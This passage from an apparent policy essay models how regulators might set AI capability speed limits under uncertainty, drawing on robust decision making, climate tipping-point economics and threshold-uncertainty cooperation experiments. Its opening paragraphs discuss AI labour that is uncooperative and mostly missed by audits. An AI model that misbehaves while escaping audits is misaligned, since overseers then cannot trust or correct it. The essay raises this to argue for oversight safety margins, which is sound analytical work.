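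EleutherAI constructed an extreme case in which audits catch only about 7 per cent of uncooperative AI labour. In this case, nearly 40 per cent of AI labour is uncooperative today, and the share rises smoothly until nearly all of it is uncooperative, with no obvious sign in the observed rate. EleutherAI does not consider this case plausible, but it fits today's observations as well as the central estimate does.

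The remedy is a safety margin. A regulator who wants to keep the true rate below 10 per cent, and believes that audits catch at least 30 per cent of misbehaviour, should act before the observed rate reaches 3 per cent. That is only half a percentage point above the rate in the model's starting data.

Better measurement would allow a smaller margin. EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and auditing them again with newer tools. Suppose the original audit found misbehaviour in 2 per cent of tasks, and later audits of the same model found 3, 3.5 and 3.6 per cent. The true rate is probably not much above 3.6 per cent, so the original audit caught roughly half. EleutherAI reports that newer audits of the same Anthropic models find more misbehaviour. But this estimate always comes after a delay, during which the share that audits catch may have changed.

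### Three ways to choose a speed limit

This example again treats only G as uncertain, between 2 and 6. If the gap has a resting point, society gains 7 from a limit of 0.7, 10 from a limit of 1 and 12 from a limit of 1.4, in invented units. If it does not, society loses 5. The table also includes a rule that starts with a limit of 1 and permanently cuts it to 0.7 if the gap reaches 2. Regret is how much worse a rule does than the best rule for the true value of G.

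| Rule | Cases with a resting point | Average value | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.7 | 100% | 7.0 | 7 | 5 |
| Limit of 1 | 82% | 7.3 | −5 | 12 |
| Limit of 1.4 | 55% | 4.3 | −5 | 15 |
| Limit of 1, cut to 0.7 if the gap reaches 2 | 100% | 9.3 | 7 | 3 |

Among the three fixed limits, a government that maximises expected value chooses 1, because it has the highest average. This choice depends on the size of the loss from failure, since a limit of 0.7 would have the higher average if that loss were 7 instead of 5. A government that prepares for the worst case chooses 0.7 and doesn't need to estimate any probabilities.

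A serious weakness of the worst-case rule is that its answer depends on which values of G one considers possible. The highest limit that works for every G from 2 to 6 is 0.74. Adding a 1 per cent chance that G is only 1 barely changes the average value of setting the limit at 1, which falls from 7.3 to 7.2, but it lowers the highest limit that always works to 0.37. If G could be any positive number, only a complete stop would be certain to work. Excluding values below 3 from the original range raises the limit to 1.10.

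Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues developed another approach, for use under deep uncertainty, when people do not know, or do not agree on, how likely various futures are or what their actions would lead to. Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best action for it. In Lempert's approach, they start with a proposed strategy, test it under many possible conditions, find out where it fails and then revise it. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) explains that the aim is to find strategies that hold up under many conditions and can adapt. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water supply, energy and coastal protection among the method's uses.

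In the readiness-gap model, an analyst could start with a limit of 1 and find that it fails whenever G is below 2.72. The analyst would then look for a sign that identifies these cases early enough to lower the limit. If the gap starts below 2 and G is above 2.89, the gap never reaches 2 under a limit of 1. If G is lower, the gap reaches 2 while safeguards are still improving by at least 0.74 points a year, so cutting the limit to 0.7 makes the gap shrink. The adaptive rule in the last row of the table therefore makes this cut when the gap reaches 2. It is as safe as the strict limit and allows faster growth in 78 per cent of cases.

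The rule works only if somebody measures the gap and acts on the result. When G is 2, the cut has to take effect before the gap passes 2.70, about two and a half years after it reaches 2. A law that takes 18 months would be in time. But if measurements understate the gap by 0.4 points, the government starts to act only when the true gap is 2.4. It then has about a year left, so the same law would be too late.

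A rule like this also needs a trigger that everyone knows in advance. Kolt and colleagues point out that prominent AI regulations allow for revision without specifying what information should lead to it. For instance, it is unclear what evidence would make the EU add a system to its list of high-risk uses. They defend some of this vagueness because no rule can anticipate every situation. However, a government that has not agreed on what counts as a warning may spend much of its available time arguing about it.

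*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines two challenges to robust choice. The first is that it may implicitly rely on probabilities. Saying that a limit works in 82 per cent of cases means giving every case some weight, and a different spread of values gave 72 per cent. The second is to explain why anyone should accept a strategy that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The adaptive rule partly avoids both problems, since it works for every G in the range and has the highest average in the table. Few real choices will include such an option, and the rule would still fail if G were far below 2.

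### What a safe record rules out

As capability grows without a disaster, people learn something about where the threshold is not. Suppose some danger begins at an unknown level between 160 and 260 on a capability index, with every level equally likely. Developers advance 20 points at a time. If they have not crossed the threshold so far, the chance that the next step crosses it is

h = length of the step / length of the unexplored range

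This chance is 20 per cent for the first step, then 25, 33 and 50 per cent, and the fifth step is certain to cross the threshold. Reaching 220 safely rules out every level up to 220. But 230 and 250 are still equally likely to be the threshold, because 220 would have been safe in either case.

A safe record is more reassuring if there may be no threshold. If the chance that none exists starts at 50 per cent, it rises to 71 per cent once capability has safely reached 220. The next step still carries a 14 per cent risk, up from 10 per cent for the first. This increase depends on all possible threshold levels being equally likely at the start. If low levels were much more likely than high ones, each safe step could make the next one less risky.

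The formula comes from climate economics. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who chooses a carbon tax without knowing the temperature at which the climate will tip irreversibly, and who learns by observing how the climate responds. Besides their usual harm, extra emissions raise the chance of crossing the threshold and can leave the world less able to cope if that happens. The possibility of tipping raises the best tax by more as time passes, and lowers peak warming under that tax by up to 0.5 °C.

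An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), assumes that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from the highest temperature so far to 4.27 °C above the 1900 level. In the most severe case of one type of tipping point, crossing the threshold doubles the long-run warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide. The best policy then limits peak warming to 2.8 °C, compared with 3.3 °C if tipping were impossible. Given the paper's starting temperature of about 0.7 °C, the lower peak reduces the chance of crossing the threshold only from about 73 to 58 per cent.

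The best policy in this model allows more than a 50% chance of tipping, because emission cuts cost money immediately, while tipping does serious damage but leaves an economy that can adapt. A government could use the same formula for AI, but it shouldn't accept that much risk if it believed the disaster would be permanent.

The policymaker may also dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. In *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), this aversion raises the best tax further, though the increase was slight in the 2012 version.

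Not all such models imply that policy should tighten as the safe record grows. In a climate model by Wiskich (2019), learning that tipping has not occurred lowers the best tax. One possible reason is that the risk of the next step can rise while the total risk still ahead falls. If developers in the earlier example plan to stop at 220, they face a total risk of 60 per cent at 160 but only 33 per cent once they have safely reached 200, even though the step from 200 to 220 is the riskiest of the three.

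A record of safe progress is evidence of safety only under conditions that people have tried, and only if the effects of crossing the threshold would already be visible. If the danger comes from the speed of change, years of safe progress at 15 index points a year are little evidence that 30 points a year is safe. A system can also leave its resting state very slowly, so capability may already have passed the threshold while everything still looks normal.

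People can learn more if they understand the mechanism. In the readiness-gap model with k at 1, if the gap stops growing under a limit of 1, G must be above 2.72. This raises from 55 to 67 per cent the chance that a limit of 1.4 would also work. The size of the gap is even more informative, because it settles at 1.86 if G is 3, at 1.43 if G is 4 and at 1.23 if G is 6. With a precise measurement, people could therefore calculate the highest safe speed before trying it. However, an error of 0.2 points could make a G of 4 look like a G of 6, and the inference is valid only if the equation is right.

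### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

The discussion so far assumes that a single government chooses the target. When several parties have to hold back together, an uncertain threshold also changes their incentives. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that uncertainty about how much damage a catastrophe would do had no effect on cooperation, but uncertainty about the location of the threshold made cooperation collapse.

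Their follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. The team divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member, including the contributor. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The students first announced non-binding pledges and then chose their contributions.

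The threshold averaged 150 chips in all five versions, but a computer drew it at random from a different range in each. The students knew the range.

| Range of the threshold | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
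| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one group had any chance of avoiding it, at 7 per cent.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this sharp change from the players' incentives. Suppose everyone else contributes enough for the group to be completely safe if you do your part. If the threshold is spread over 10 chips, withholding one chip raises the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which costs you €1.50 on average. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return, so it is worth buying. If the threshold is spread over 20 chips, withholding a chip costs you €0.75 on average, so you do better by keeping your money. The two costs are equal when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In every version, the group would have been better off making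 itself completely safe.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that in the favourable case, nature itself enforces the agreement. When the threshold is too uncertain, people have to enforce it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and uses trade restrictions to keep countries from staying outside or breaking the rules.

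The students played only once, and the uncertainty never changed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a more realistic sequence. Groups of six played ten rounds, and in three of the four versions they knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In two of these versions, an unexpected warning in the sixth round narrowed the range. A warning that put the threshold between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but did not reliably prevent it. A warning that put it between $84 and $156 did not help.

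In most of these experiments, players knew the probabilities. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when players did not know them. It helped if players signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. The evidence is mixed, though. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites one study that found worse outcomes when probabilities were unknown and another that found no significant effect.

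### From students to AI developers

The incentive that undermined cooperation in the laboratory also exists among AI developers. If a dangerous level could be anywhere within the next 100 index points, a company that advances by one point adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of disaster but keeps all the profit. If everyone knew the level to within 5 points, the same advance could add 20 percentage points. A company might then hold back out of self-interest if it expected the others to do the same.

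The experiments also suggest that better forecasts may not bring about cooperation until they are very precise. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved several. Warning signs for AI are unlikely to be that precise, since they have worked poorly even where much longer records exist. An agreement among developers would therefore need inspections and penalties. Fining every company that exceeds a stated capability level would give companies a known threshold, even if nobody knew where the real danger began.

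The exact dividing line does not carry over to AI, because it depends on the stakes. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at 158 chips, and full cooperation would have been in each student's interest even with a range of 100 to 200. A company could lose far more in an AI catastrophe than it would gain by moving slightly ahead, which should make restraint easier, but only if the company believes in the danger. Every student knew that there was a threshold and how much they would lose if it was crossed, while AI developers disagree about both.

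Other differences make cooperation harder. In the game, a generous player could make up for a selfish one by buying extra chips, but if one laboratory builds a dangerous system, harm may follow even if all the others show restraint. A student who held back chips gained only the money saved, whereas a laboratory that moves ahead may also take customers and staff from its rivals, so laboratories have more to lose by holding back.

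On the other hand, there are only a few leading laboratories, they deal with each other repeatedly, and governments can bind them by law. Repetition alone may not be enough, since the groups Hurlstone and colleagues studied also did badly over ten rounds when nothing reduced the uncertainty. Legal force is a larger difference, because the students could not punish anyone who broke a pledge.

### When two models fit the same past

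All of these methods assume that the model has roughly the right form. Suppose that capability has grown by 1 point a year for a long time and the readiness gap has stayed at 1.43. The readiness-gap model with k at 1 and G at 4 fits this record, but a simpler model with no threshold also fits it. In the simpler model, safeguards improve by 0.7 points a year for every point of the gap, however wide the gap gets.

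The two models make very different predictions if growth rises to 2 points a year.

| Years after growth doubles | Gap with a threshold | Gap without a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Long run | Grows without limit | 2.9 |

If the safe set includes every gap up to 6, a speed limit of 2 passes the test in the simpler model but fails it in the other. No amount of past data at the old speed could show which model is right. Even after growth doubles, the models' predictions differ by only about 0.1 points in the first year, so a regulator with rough measurements might need two or three years to tell them apart. Sampling thousands of values for k and G would not reveal the problem either, because every run would use the same equation.

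A tiny change in one parameter can alter a forecast as much as switching models would. In the growth equation that Jafari and colleagues use, dI/dt = a I^p, suppose capability I starts at 1 and a is 1 per year. Capability then becomes infinite after 20 years if p is 1.05, but never does if p is 0.95. Yet by the time capability has risen tenfold, the percentage growth rate is only 12 per cent above its starting value in the first case and 11 per cent below it in the second. With noisy benchmarks, both curves could easily fit the same data.

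A target that passes a test in one model has therefore passed only under that model's assumptions. Modellers can rely less on any one model by repeating the test in every rival that fits past data. A limit of 1 keeps the gap at 1.43 in both models here, so a government that could not decide between them could adopt that limit. The limit might still fail in a model that nobody has written down yet.
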